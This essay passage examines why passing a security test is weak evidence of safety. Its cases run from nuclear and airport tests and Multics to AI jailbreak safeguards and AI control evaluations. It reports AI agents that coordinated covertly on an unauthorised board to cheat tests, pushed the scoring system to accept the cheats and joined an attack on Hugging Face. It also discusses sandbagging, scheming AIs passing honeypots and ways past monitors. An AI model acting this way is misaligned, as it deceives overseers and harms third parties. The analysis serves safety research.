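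Critics object mainly to the loss of independence. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and considers the change legally dubious. A 2005 law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" at least every three years, including force-on-force exercises, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. It is debatable whether watching an operator's exercise meets that requirement.

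The dispute is old. The NRC cancelled the original programme in the summer of 1998 and reinstated it that November after dissenting staff went to the press. The industry then proposed running the exercises itself. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's testing team, called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the September 2001 attacks made that politically impossible.

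The NRC can test the critics' objection before 2028. During the current cycle, it will run one exercise at each plant and observe another that the operator runs. If the operators' exercises reveal as many serious weaknesses as the NRC's, the case for the change will be stronger. If plants do much better in their own exercises, that will suggest the operators' attacks are too easy. The comparison will be harder without the old labels, so the NRC would need to record how far the attackers got each time.

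### Airport tests without warning

Airport inspectors can test screeners without notice because an undercover tester with a fake bomb looks like any other passenger. GAO told Congress in 2000 that screeners missed 13% of the dangerous objects that government testers carried through checkpoints in 1978, and 20% in 1987. GAO also reported that screeners did worse when the tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might do. Detection rates therefore depend on the adversary model, just as the results of mock assaults do.

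The government now keeps most detection rates secret. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department did not publish the figure, but its inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress the results were "disappointing and troubling". Roth added that the testers were auditors with no special training, so trained attackers would presumably have done at least as well.

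If the 70 attempts were independent, the screeners' true detection rate was probably no higher than about 12%. They may not have been, since one team could have reused a few hiding methods. Even so, the attempts are much stronger evidence about ordinary performance than two announced exercises could be.

Covert tests can leak too. In 2006 the same department's inspector general reported that staff at San Francisco's airport had used surveillance cameras to track undercover testers in 2003 and 2004, and had warned screeners that the testers were coming.

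A surprise mock assault on a nuclear plant would be dangerous because the guards carry loaded weapons. But inspectors could test parts of the defence without warning the guards on duty, for example by setting off a fence alarm at night and timing the response. At Y-12, such a test might have revealed the broken camera and the guards' habit of ignoring alarms before the protesters did.

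## Systems that passed their tests and were later broken

At Y-12, the break-in came about two months after a favourable assessment of the alarms. Software flaws can survive much longer, and in 2026 AI systems found serious ones in programs that people had been testing for well over a decade. Some safeguards on AI models have failed much sooner after a reassuring result. But people hear more about systems that break than about systems that hold, so nobody can work out from these cases how often a clean result is wrong.

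### The Multics evaluation

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted one computer at the Pentagon to serve users with different security clearances, instead of using a separate machine for each level of secrecy. One candidate was Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, whose designers had made security a main goal since 1965. The Air Force proposed a project to improve its security, but Honeywell declined at first because it considered Multics secure enough already. Karger and Schell carried out their evaluation to provide evidence that Multics was not secure enough.

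The evaluation took less than half of one person's working time. The testers aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They developed their attacks on a Multics machine at an Air Force research centre, then used them on the machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They tried, as a spy would, to read or alter sensitive data without the staff noticing.

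To check the hardware, the testers wrote a program that ran one of 22 security tests every minute. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and made about 69,000 attempts, and no component failed. But while experimenting with the program, the testers noticed that an unusual arrangement of instructions made the hardware skip its access check. Engineers had introduced this error when they modified MIT's machine, and had then made the same change at every other site. The tests were good evidence that the hardware rarely failed at random, but an attacker who knew about the error could still exploit it.

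The testers also found three weaknesses in the software, in a search they described as neither exhaustive nor systematic. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck recalls that one was in an obsolete interface left over from a student's thesis. The testers used this weakness to copy MIT's password file. Van Vleck had written the code that stored the passwords, and at a meeting the testers handed him a slip of paper with his own password on it. MIT's staff regularly checked when system files had last changed, but the testers had altered those dates to avoid detection.

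Karger and Schell concluded in 1974 that Multics was "not certifiably secure". They still thought it much better than other systems of the time. They wrote that the Air Force could use it for secret and top secret work in a restricted setting, but not in an open one where some users might be hostile.

According to Karger and Schell, a Honeywell press release said that the Air Force had found some security problems in Multics, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system. The release appeared in an internal newsletter and a Phoenix newspaper, though Karger and Schell could not find copies when they wrote about it in 2002. The testers had delayed their report until the weaknesses it described were repaired. But Honeywell treated the repair of a few known flaws as evidence that no others remained, which a brief and unsystematic search could not show.

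The testers had also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the protections, in the software for the next Multics machine, the 6180. They wanted to know whether Honeywell's quality checks would catch it. The checks missed it, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system. The trap door was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous.

The 1974 report briefly hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during General Motors' intensive security audit of its own Multics system. Van Vleck writes that no back door was ever discovered in a 6180 Multics. Karger and Schell's account is more convincing because they describe both planting the trap door and its discovery.

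The trap door was in effect a positive control for Honeywell's quality checks. One miss is too few to estimate a miss rate, but it shows that software containing a deliberate back door could pass them. For several years afterwards, people at MIT contacted the testers whenever the system crashed for no clear reason, in case another trap door was responsible. The testers had left none behind, but MIT had no easy way to confirm this.

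### Old flaws in well-tested software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving many copies of the model the same program's source code and a short prompt asking for a vulnerability. Each copy focused on a different file, read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and reported either a flaw or that it had found none.

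Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The table lists three of the oldest and one that other researchers found later that year in PHP, a programming language for websites.

| Software | Approximate age | What the flaw had survived | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 27 years | Scrutiny of a system known mainly for its security | Crash a machine remotely |
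| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Years of use and review | Run code on a machine remotely |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | 16 years | Heavy fuzzing and human review | Crash the program |
| PHP | 14 years | An external audit and several AI-assisted ones | Run code on a web server without logging in |

Researchers had run fuzzers on FFmpeg with millions of video files without triggering its flaw. The program splits each frame into numbered slices, and its programmers had used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A normal frame has only a handful of slices, so no real slice was given that number. An attacker could build a frame with enough slices to reach it, which would make the program write to the wrong part of its memory. As with Irvine's hidden back door, random inputs were very unlikely to trigger the flaw, but someone who read the code could work out how to trigger it.

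The mistake dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code, so earlier tests could not have found the vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working attack, so it is better evidence about the limits of fuzzing than about danger to users.

Finding the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs of the model, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If every run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have missed it about 90% of the time. The real chances varied because the model read different files in different runs, but the example shows that a modest search, even with a very capable model, can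 easily miss a flaw and produce a clean result.

The blog flyingpenguin argues that an earlier Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw, and that FreeBSD had already patched it when Anthropic credited Mythos with the discovery. The dispute matters for judging Mythos, but earlier tests of FreeBSD had missed the flaw for 17 years whichever model found it.

### PHP's memory problem

PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) report in *PHP2Shell* that every version of the past decade, going back to version 5.4, had at least one of the vulnerabilities they found. TWiT.tv's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast summary, dates the problem to 2012.

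People had come close to finding the attack several times. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that first reported a working attack, traces the idea to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP by making it run out of memory at the wrong moment. In 2020 someone reported a bug in how PHP cleaned up after running out of memory, but it looked harmless.

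The problem came up again in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in years. Calif credits the auditors with rediscovering it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) instead credits a developer who was fixing a different issue from the audit. The developers suspected that an attack might be possible but could not find one.

They tried to fix the problem, but every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking software that other people had written for PHP, and the small security team could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted over many months, partly because the flaw seemed less urgent while nobody knew how to use it to run code on a server. The foundation has since called the delay a "structural failure".

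Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 and did not expect to find anything critical, because many others had already examined PHP with AI. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. A few months before the audit, Calif had also searched PHP for remnants of another well-known type of flaw and found nothing that an attacker could exploit by default. That result may well have been correct, but it covered only one type of flaw. When Calif asked questions based on Esser's work from 2004, it had its first results within days.

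On 11 August both Calif and OpenAI reported the problem to PHP's developers, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and that Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The groups were not entirely separate, since OpenAI had funded Calif's audit. But three teams found the same underlying problem within two weeks, after at least a decade in which nobody had reported a working attack of this kind, so the problem had evidently become much easier to find.

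Better models were probably only part of the reason. Calif used models that anyone could buy, and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. Without that history, the same models might have found nothing. A report of a clean result should therefore state which model was used, what the testers knew, and what they asked the model to look for.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities in November. One of them existed because an October fix was incomplete.

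### How quickly a clean result can go out of date

These systems were broken because the people and models attacking them had improved since the earlier tests, not because the software had become weaker. Defenders who rely on a clean test result therefore need to know how soon stronger attackers will arrive.

Carlini and colleagues measured one such change. They asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks and got partway to an attack in another 29 cases. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

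Suppose a company had used Opus 4.6 to test whether anyone could exploit a similar weakness, and each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of success. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would all fail 61% of the time. Even if a safe system would always pass, that clean result would only reduce the probability that the system was unsafe from 50% to 38%. Soon afterwards, a much stronger model could have broken in. The original test would have been weak evidence of security even when it was run, and almost no evidence once attackers had the new model.

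A second experiment covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the programs, and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Developers who relied on Opus 4.6 would have seen no sign that those ten programs could be taken over.

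The same problem affects AI developers who replace their models every few months. Safeguards that withstand a red team of older models may fail against a newer model. The developers would have to repeat the test with attackers at least as capable as the new model, or explain why its extra ability does not help it defeat the safeguards.

### Safeguards on AI models

Safeguards against misuse have been tested the same way. Many AI models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a way to get an answer anyway. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic tested them mainly against universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a range of forbidden questions.

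*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first exercise, in which Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one. In February 2025 the company opened an improved version to the public for a week. The public test had eight levels, each with a different forbidden question.

| | Invited exercise | Public challenge |
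|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The difference between the public's result and the invited testers' could easily be luck, so it doesn't establish that the public was better at finding universal jailbreaks. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a success rate of about 0.3%. If each of the 183 invited testers had the same chance, the probability that none of them would succeed was 58%, or 44% when calculated by hours instead of people.

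By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the first exercise could show only that fewer than about 1.6% of similar testers would find a universal jailbreak. The public challenge was consistent with this and would contradict only the stronger claim that no universal jailbreak existed.

The two groups also attacked different systems. The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic changed the classifiers to block fewer of them before the public challenge. A safeguard that blocks more is usually harder to get past, so the prototype's clean result was weak evidence about its replacement.

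Published research defences have done worse when other people attacked them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the material that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

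Many of the original tests used fixed collections of attacks, often older than the defence. Such a test has a weak adversary model, because a real attacker will change tactics in response to a new defence. The low success rates may have been accurate for the attacks tried, but they were misleading as predictions of how often an attacker targeting that particular defence would succeed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

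A pass-or-fail result would have hidden that progress, since both models failed. It could also have been misleading if the experts had stopped after six hours, because the second model would have passed. Users learn much more about which attackers the safeguards would stop when a report includes how much effort an attack took. Seven hours of expert work might deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

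### The systems nobody hears about

All these cases have a selection problem. Suppose 1,000 systems pass a security test and attackers later break 20 of them. If journalists cover only those 20, readers will see only failures, although 98% of the systems were not broken. If only 25 systems had passed, the coverage would be the same, but the test would be nearly useless. Readers therefore need to know how many systems passed.

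Researchers select their examples as well. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls the finds that Anthropic announced "hair-raising anecdotes". Carlini and colleagues could describe only a small part of what they had found, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. They chose to discuss three bugs in detail because those bugs were particularly interesting. The three show how long a flaw can survive, but they can't be used to estimate how long a typical one does.

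The experiment on 1,000 open-source projects is more useful here, because Carlini and colleagues reported the number of attempts along with the successes. Mythos Preview produced roughly 600 crashes of any severity in about 7,000 runs, so more than 90% of the runs caused none. It took full control of ten programs, or about 1 run in 700. A list of those ten programs alone would not show how rarely the model succeeded. The failed runs do not prove that the other programs were safe, since the model had only one try at each entry point.

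Selection can also hide failures, since a system that was broken may appear to have held if nobody announced the break. Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that managers whose systems had been broken into were reluctant to let anyone publish the details. Attackers have even more reason to keep quiet. Esser found the PHP memory flaw in 2004 and withheld his attack. Calif writes that two commercial companies then developed their own attacks and did not publish them either.

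However, counting every reported break can greatly exaggerate the number of flaws. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

Researchers would have to take a list of systems that passed a test and attack all of them again to find out how often clean results mislead. Of the studies discussed here, the one by Nasr and colleagues comes closest to this, because they retested a set of defences instead of collecting stories of break-ins. But their set was small and they chose it themselves, so the failure rate might be lower for other defences, or for safeguards that a company maintains and repairs.

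### Designs that held up better

Some systems have resisted attack better than others, possibly because of their designs. Multics had many security problems, but Karger and Schell found almost no buffer overflows in its published history. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a space than it can hold, which may let an attacker take control. By 2002, overflows were one of the most common ways to break into computers.

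Multics avoided buffer overflows through several independent design choices. Its programming language required programmers to state the maximum length of a text string, and cut off anything longer. The hardware prevented data from being run as a program. The layout of memory made any overflow that did occur harder to exploit. These choices made the whole class of attack difficult, so the designers did not have to find and repair each case separately.

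They did something similar after the Air Force's break-in. The testers had exploited a supervisor program that handled its inputs incorrectly. Van Vleck writes that Honeywell's 6180 had hardware that checked such inputs automatically. This also protected programs in which nobody had yet found the same mistake.

Two of the 2026 results suggest that design can limit the damage a flaw can do. The worst flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported from a thousand runs on OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. They also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps different customers' software apart on a shared computer. Its programmers used a language that prevents most memory errors, but the flaw was in one of the few operations where they had to switch that protection off. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working attack. A stronger model might,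 so this result could also go out of date.

The mail program qmail has one of the longest records of public testing. In 1997 Daniel Bernstein, who wrote it, offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. The program was widely used, which gave people another reason to attack it. Ten years later, in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), Bernstein wrote that nobody had found a hole. He attributed this to writing less code, making fewer mistakes in it, and reducing the amount of code that could do harm if it was wrong.

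But in 2005 another researcher, Georgi Guninski, had reported flaws that could appear if qmail used several gigabytes of memory. Bernstein rejected the report, saying nobody would give the program that much. By 2020 computers had far more memory, and the security company Qualys used one of the flaws to break into a standard installation. The design had held for more than twenty years, partly because of an assumption about memory that was no longer true.

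## Where AI control evaluations differ from security tests

A developer who runs a control evaluation can examine the adversary, because it is an AI on the developer's own computers, whereas Bernstein could not examine the hackers who might attack qmail. This access can make a clean result more convincing than one from an ordinary security test. But the AI may recognise the test or hold back, and the developer may replace the AI within months.

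### The argument in four premises

To get from "the red team failed" to "the AI would fail too", a developer needs four premises:

1. The red team is at least as good at finding and carrying out attacks as the deployed AI.
2. The test resembles deployment, or is harder on the safeguards.
3. The evaluators would recognise a successful attack.
4. The step from the measured results to the real risk errs on the safe side.

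*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) outlines a safety case that includes versions of three of these. The red team's attacks must set an upper bound on the AI's abilities, the test results must set a lower bound on how well the safeguards will work in deployment, and the extrapolation to deployment must be conservative.

In the experiments with many testers, people and AI agents missed different flaws on the university network, which is a reason to doubt that the red team will match the AI. A red team can therefore be better than the AI overall and still overlook an attack that the AI would find.

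A security test can be easier than a real attack. In the 1990s, nuclear plants often won exercises in which they had extra guards and the mock attackers never used some of the abilities in the design basis threat.

Evaluators can fail to recognise success, as AI models did when they rejected hundreds of correct reports of software flaws. They can also define success too loosely. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* notes that if the red team wins by creating "a security vulnerability", it has a strong incentive to look for the weakest vulnerability that might qualify. A loose definition makes safe systems fail more often without making unsafe ones pass.

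The retested AI defences, most of which failed against attacks designed for them, are a warning about extrapolation.

### What developers know about the adversary

In a control evaluation, AI developers have access to the potential attacker. They can run the model they plan to deploy thousands of times, measure its abilities, and train copies of it to carry out attacks that people have devised. Organizations that defend against human attackers can't do this, so they have to make assumptions about who might attack. For example, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide what kinds of terrorists might attack a nuclear plant, and it left out those who might arrive by air.

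*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an early statement of AI control by Redwood Research, the nonprofit that introduced it, compares an untrusted AI to an employee who may secretly be working for someone else. Companies that take security seriously assume some of their staff are compromised and try to limit the harm those people could do, which they find easier than making sure everyone is loyal.

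According to Redwood Research, an AI would also have three disadvantages compared with the red team:

- It would have less time to plan in private. Current models do most of their long reasoning in written text, which developers can monitor, while a red team can spend weeks planning.
- It would usually know less about the safeguards.
- It would get little practice. A red team whose attack fails can learn from the failure and try again, but an AI that is caught may not get another chance.

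Balesni and colleagues add that the red team can use tools the AI lacks, such as a search engine, and get help from weaker AI models that the developer trusts.

In ordinary security testing, the real attacker usually has more time and information than the testers. A penetration tester may have two weeks and little inside knowledge, while a foreign intelligence service may have two years and a spy on the staff. In a control evaluation, the red team can have more of both than the adversary it represents, so its failure is more informative.

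A failed attack in deployment can also expose the AI. Redwood Research recommends counting this as a win for the safeguards, because people would then be much more likely to shut the system down. The important question is whether the AI would succeed before it was caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, exposes the AI with probability c, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the AI keeps trying until one of the first two happens,

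chance that it succeeds before being caught = s / (s + c)

Suppose s is 0.6%, the upper bound from the rule of three after 500 independent failures. If the safeguards expose the AI in 30% of attempts, its chance of succeeding before being exposed is about 2%. If they expose it in 1% of attempts, the chance is about 38%. Evaluators should report how many of the failed attacks the safeguards detected, because zero successes alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

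A developer that catches one copy of an AI misbehaving has a reason to distrust every copy and can stop them all, whereas catching one human intruder does little to stop the others.

### Assuming the worst

Evaluators can also give the red team abilities that the AI may not have. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists assumptions that Redwood often makes in its control research: the AI is always trying to get past the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, can plan without leaving any trace, and can coordinate with its copies. Safeguards that hold under these assumptions should also hold against an AI that lacks some of these abilities.

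The essay compares this approach to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The comparison is imperfect because developers may be able to keep information from their own AI more easily than governments can keep it from foreign spies.

Assuming the worst is also practical because nobody has a good way to measure some of these abilities, such as how well an AI could coordinate with its copies without communicating. If developers could argue that their AI lacked these abilities, they would also have more opportunities to choose experiments that happened to make it look safe.

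These assumptions cover how well the AI can plan, but not how well it can carry out an attack. The red team therefore still has to produce attacks that work, and evaluators estimate the risk from how often its attacks succeed. If evaluators also assumed that the AI had unlimited skill, no safeguard could pass.

Redwood Research favoured these assumptions for about half of control research, but had become less enthusiastic about them over the previous year. They are most useful for safety cases that outsiders can check, and the essay expresses growing doubt that AI companies will produce many of those. They can also lead developers to neglect easy safeguards that would probably work against a less capable AI.

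### Is the red team good enough?

Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is better than the AI at defeating safeguards. They add that a red team may not be able to outperform a sufficiently capable AI system. The red team's extra time, information and practice make it plausible that it outperforms weaker systems, but someone still has to check this for each new model.

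In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small comparison of AI models and a human researcher at judging attack ideas (METR, 2026). The best model correctly classified 59% of 32 ideas as good or bad, while the researcher got about 90% of a random 12 right. Guessing would have scored 50%. The result supports the premise for the models of that time, but judging ideas is easier to test than carrying them out. A person had also decided which ideas were good, which may have favoured the researcher.

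*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises the more general objection that failing a test is not strong evidence that an AI lacks an ability, although passing can show that it has one. Someone may later find a better way to use the same model. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

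In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a defender of control evaluations replies that the red team only has to draw out the abilities the AI could draw out of itself, not everything it could ever do. AI systems may not be very good at drawing out their own abilities. Barnett and Thiergart, however, think a misaligned AI might be much better at using its abilities than evaluators are at finding them.

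Which side is right probably depends on the deployment. An AI that has to work within fixed software can't easily give itself better tools, but one that writes and runs its own programs might be able to. Evaluators should therefore let the red team build any tools that the AI could build in deployment.

Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that the developer loses if the AI finds even one attack that nobody looked for. The reply gives the example of N strategies that seem equally good in advance, of which the red team finds and tests all but one. If N is 20 and the safeguards stop all 19 strategies tested, the remaining one has a 1 in 21 chance of working, assuming every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The developer therefore doesn't necessarily lose if the red team misses one strategy.

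However, the example assumes that the missing strategy is similar to the rest, and the red team may have missed it because it is different. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems learn from different material than people do, so they may notice threats that people overlook. If so, nobody can use the failure of the other 19 strategies to estimate the chance that the last one works.

A capable red team may also have little incentive to succeed. If its employer wants to release a product, every serious flaw the team finds may delay the release. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying red teams partly according to the flaws they find, giving them no shares in the developer, and including outsiders such as government institutes. They describe getting the incentives right as an open problem.

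### An AI that holds back

A developer may use AI models to search for attacks, or may decide how strong the red team needs to be by measuring a model's abilities. In either case, a model could weaken the test by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. Evaluators can show that it is unable to sandbag, monitor it for signs that it intends to, or train it in a way that makes sandbagging difficult.

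To do the last of these, evaluators collect examples of excellent work on tasks like those in the test and train the model to imitate them. If it then does well on the training tasks, it should find it very hard to fake incompetence on similar test tasks. This depends on several conditions:

- The model cannot resist the training or notice that the test differs from it.
- The examples are at least as good as the model's own best work.
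- The examples show the approach that suits the model best. If they solve physics problems with exact mathematics, for instance, the model may stop using computer simulations even if it would do better with them.

The second condition is a serious problem for very capable models. Barnett and Thiergart write that training might reveal whether a model can exploit known kinds of security flaws, but nobody can provide examples of undiscovered attacks.

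Evaluators can also compare a series of models of increasing size. If scores on dangerous tasks rise steadily and then suddenly fall or level off, the largest model may be sandbagging. But Balesni and colleagues warn that this comparison works only if abilities increase predictably with size, and some seem to appear abruptly.

Training can introduce the opposite error. Redwood Research notes that training may teach a model new skills instead of revealing the ones it already had. The model then looks more dangerous than it was before training. This may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but it won't make a dangerous model look safe.

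*Red vs Blue, but for Evals* suggests using a red team to test the evaluation itself. The blue team describes the evaluation and how it will use the results to make decisions. The red team then proposes a strategy that an untrustworthy model could use to influence those decisions. As models become more capable and more aware of their situation, the blue team has to stop basing decisions on some of the simpler evaluations, though these may still be useful for research.

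Positive controls, such as planted weaknesses, are a less reliable check on a model tester than on a human one. A sandbagging model that recognised a planted weakness could report it and withhold the real ones, so its high score on the planted weaknesses would be misleading. Having people devise some of the attacks reduces this problem, provided their attacks are about as good as the model's best.

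### Testing the safeguards or testing for scheming

Some evaluators test whether an AI is scheming by putting it in honeypots, which are situations where it seems to have an opportunity to misbehave, and seeing whether it misbehaves. Control evaluations instead test whether the safeguards would stop the AI if it were scheming.

The AI itself decides how a honeypot test turns out. Balesni and colleagues write that a scheming AI might behave well because it suspects a test or thinks the opportunity is not worth the risk of getting caught. They add that it might misbehave so rarely that a short test would probably miss it, even if it couldn't tell tests from real work.

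Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* suggests that developers could probably test a model on only about a thousandth as many inputs as it will receive in deployment. With 1,000 test inputs and a million deployment inputs, an AI that misbehaves on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing the test, and would then misbehave about 100 times in deployment.

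The essay also calculates how good such a test would have to be. In its example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming and wants a test that blocks 95% of scheming models but only 10% of the others. Passing the test would divide the odds that the model was scheming by 18, reducing the probability from 20% to about 1.4%. According to the essay, honeypots might divide the odds by two, leaving a probability of 11%, but it is hard to see how they could divide them by ten.

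A determined search for bad behaviour can probably make almost any model misbehave, whether or not it is scheming. In Kaur's terms, searching harder raises q0 along with q1, and the test gets worse at telling scheming models from non-scheming ones.

A control evaluation mostly avoids these problems. The red team directs the attacks, so the outcome does not depend on whether the AI would attack on its own, and the AI gains nothing by behaving well. Redwood Research's *AI Control* argues that as models get better at recognising tests, it will become harder to verify that they are trustworthy and more important to limit the harm they could do if they are not.

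An AI that recognizes the test can still behave differently in the parts that rely on its honest effort. Human reviewers who know about a control evaluation may also read more carefully than usual, just as guards are more alert when they expect a mock attack.

Developers can combine the two kinds of evidence. If there is a 20% chance that an AI is scheming and a 5% chance that it would then cause a disaster, the overall risk is 1%. A clean honeypot test that halved the odds of scheming would reduce the risk to about 0.6%. However, this calculation assumes that passing the test leaves the 5% unchanged. A scheming AI that is clever enough to pass is probably also better than average at getting past the safeguards, so the true reduction would be smaller.

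### Slow strategies and judgement calls

Penetration testers usually attack the real system, whereas the AI in a control evaluation often works on stand-in tasks.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, by Josh Clymer, reports that when Clymer and others tried to work out a control argument in detail, every step involved assumptions. For example, the stand-in tasks might be useless if a real AI would pursue its plan over a longer period than anyone could simulate. Clymer had imagined a control evaluation as a "magical box" that would take in a red team and a set of safeguards and produce a reliable bound on the risk, but concluded that experiments could not settle every question and that safety cases would have to include "a fair dose of judgment calls".

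One possible reply is that developers can prevent slow strategies instead of simulating them. Clymer considers it extremely important to restrict communication between AI systems and divide up their work, so that each has little time to pursue a plan. Evaluators would then need to test whether those restrictions hold, which may be easier than simulating months of work.

Evaluators can also make the test harder on the safeguards than reality by leaving some of them out, as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests. If the remaining safeguards are enough, the full set should be too. But this doesn't test the safeguards against attacks that can't be tried in the stand-in tasks, such as one that depends on months of access.

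More recent work has moved closer to real conditions. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* mentions simulated control evaluations "under conditions closer to deployment" and a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still lists how to simulate a realistic AI attacker as an open research question.

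Even supporters of control evaluations allow for large errors in the results. Redwood Research wrote that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, the actual chance would probably be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might be flawed.

These figures are a guess, but they show where more testing would help. Suppose the measured risk is 1%, and that a serious flaw in the evaluation would mean the AI was certain to succeed. If f is the probability of such a flaw, then

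actual risk = f + (1 − f) × 1%

For the actual risk to be 5%, f has to be about 4%. If the evaluators ran many more attempts and reduced the measured risk to 0.1%, the actual risk would fall only to about 4.1%. To reduce it much further, they would have to find out whether the premises were true, for example by bringing in a different red team or making the tasks more realistic.

Clymer thought control seemed to offer a robust safety argument mainly because the AI models of the time were "toddler programmers". Clymer expected to be very uncertain about whether the safeguards would hold once AI systems were as capable as the most talented people and worked much faster. By 2026 AI models were finding software flaws that people had missed for decades, so developers can no longer rely on the models' lack of programming skill.

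### Copies that work together

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn, as about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents were running in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) but used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a set of test tasks. They developed a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

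The details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports an investigation that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out on site at OpenAI. The incident was real rather than a control evaluation, but it bears on several of the premises. The agents could practise and learn from one another's failures, an advantage that was supposed to belong to the red team. They also tried to make their failures look like successes. If an AI can influence the scoring system, evaluators may not be able to trust the results.

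Running many copies of a model also changes the risk. Suppose 700 copies each make one attempt before anyone can respond, and each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one succeeds. If the copies all behave identically, that chance is only 0.6%, but if one succeeds, all 700 do. Catching one copy protects the developer only if people can stop the rest in time.

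Copies may also be easier to defend against than a crowd of different attackers, because one repair may stop them all. Defenders can also try to prevent copies from communicating. But after the July incident, a control argument that relies on isolated copies needs evidence that they are isolated. The red team should therefore test the isolation and try attacks that involve many copies at once.

### When the model changes

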